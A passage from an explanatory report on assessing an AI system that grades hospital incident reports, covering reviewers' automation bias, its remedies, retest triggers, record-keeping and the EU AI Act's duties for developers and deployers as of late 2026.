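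*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older study that gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

Some researchers think experiments exaggerate the bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. The radiologists are a counterexample because reading mammograms is their job, though they too were in an experiment.

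Real reviewers also have a harder task in one respect, because they see errors less often. Nearly a third of the radiologists' later suggestions were wrong, but a reviewer reading all of the hospital group's reports would come across only one underrated serious incident in every thousand. People who almost never find an error may stop looking carefully. Even if reviewers caught 31% of the 20 underrated reports, they would spend 1,000 hours a year to correct about six.

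*Trusting the Tool* cites research on human reviewers that suggests having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation as one remedy. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone, but otherwise they can increase it. The quotations the hospital's model must supply are quick to check, so they should help reviewers reject false alarms. They are less useful for finding serious details the model overlooked.

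Hiding the model's answer from reviewers altogether would also lose its benefits. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, models' suggestions improved diagnoses by less experienced physicians but not by specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain. A sensible compromise is for reviewers to record a grade, then see the model's and decide whether to change their own.

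Warnings about particular cases may help as well. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Three of its recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not test the two cues separately, and other models may recognise a planted error more easily than one they would make themselves.

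The hospital group can test its reviewers the same way it tests its judge. It could lower the grades of 50 serious reports, mix them in with the ordinary ones and count how many the reviewers correct. Someone would have to restore the right grades before the lowered ones affected a real investigation.

### What should trigger a retest

A test result applies to the pipeline as it was when tested. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists events that require developers to revisit a risk assessment. These include further training, access to new tools, a change in how people use the model, and serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one. The hospital group could adapt the list as follows.

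| Trigger | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces the grading model | The whole pipeline, including the judge's error rates |
| New prompt | Someone adds a sentence about allergies | All the grades and summaries, not only those about allergies |
| New input source | A second hospital's reports arrive from a different form | A fresh sample of that hospital's reports |
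| New use | A manager wants material for board papers | A new use statement and a new test |
| Change in another component | The contractor updates the name-removal program | The whole pipeline, from the original reports |
| Incident or near miss | A serious report waits a week for its review | Similar reports, and the check that should have caught it |

Developers that sign the Code must finish the new assessment before they release a changed model. The hospital group should likewise retest its prompts after every edit, however small, before using them.

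Some changes may come without warning, like the supplier's upgrade that disrupted one of MagicSchool's judges. To catch such changes, the group could run the same 100 reports through the pipeline every week. If three grades usually differ from the previous week's, but 15 differ one week, something has probably changed. This check is inexpensive but doesn't detect changes in what nurses write, so the group also needs to mark a sample of recent reports regularly and compare the results with its forecasts.

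A fixed review date is a useful backstop. Under the Code, developers update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and review their whole safety framework every year.

### What a record must contain

Another person should be able to repeat the assessment from its record. The Code defines reproducibility as the ability to obtain consistent results with the same data, methods, code and conditions. For the hospital group, that means keeping:

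- the use statement, and the pass mark with the date on which the group set it;
- the exact version of every model and program, with full prompts and settings;
- the test reports, the reference answers and the investigators' disagreements;
- what each component produced for each report, as well as the final scores;
- the judge's error rates and the cases used to measure them;
- each reviewer's first grade, the model's grade and the final decision;
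- a changelog that records what changed, when, why and who approved it.

A second assessor should expect similar error rates but not identical grades, because the model's wording is partly random. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the assessor can't rerun the test but can still re-mark the saved outputs. Keeping everything creates a privacy risk, because incident reports contain details of patients' health even without names. The group therefore has to restrict access to the reports and may have to delete some.

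Records of human review often lack detail. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not prove that anyone oversees an AI system. It recommends recording, as evidence, the reviewer's name, what that person may decide, what prompts them to step in, whom they alert and what happened when the system went wrong.

### Legal duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act imposes different duties on developers and deployers, and many of the deployers' duties do not apply yet. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and give information to firms that build on their models. Developers whose models were already on the market by then have until August 2027, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*.

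The Code is one way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. The Code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that the corresponding duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in another way.

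Signatories to the safety chapter assess their models before release, monitor them afterwards and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. Signatories keep incident records for at least five years, and technical documentation for at least ten years after a model's release.

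The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Later in August, it sent developers its first formal requests for information. Some concerned safety, external evaluation and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

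Deployers already have to support their staff's understanding of AI, and to disclose some uses, such as deepfakes. Their heavier duties concern "high-risk" systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of these systems must:

- follow the supplier's instructions;
- assign competent people to oversee the system;
- monitor it, and suspend it if it may pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
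- report serious incidents;
- keep its logs for at least six months.

An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit checks, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amended Act will also require written agreements between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers of models and components, which should reduce the confusion over responsibility that Neumann and Singh describe.

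If the hospital group were in the EU, its pipeline would probably not count as high-risk as long as it only sorted incident reports for the safety team. The classification depends more on how the pipeline is used than on whether a person approves each grade. Legal 500 notes that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement alone does not take a system out of the high-risk class. The Commission's *AI Act* page lists tools for managing workers as high-risk, so the same software could fall under the stricter rules if a manager began to rank nurses by their incident grades.
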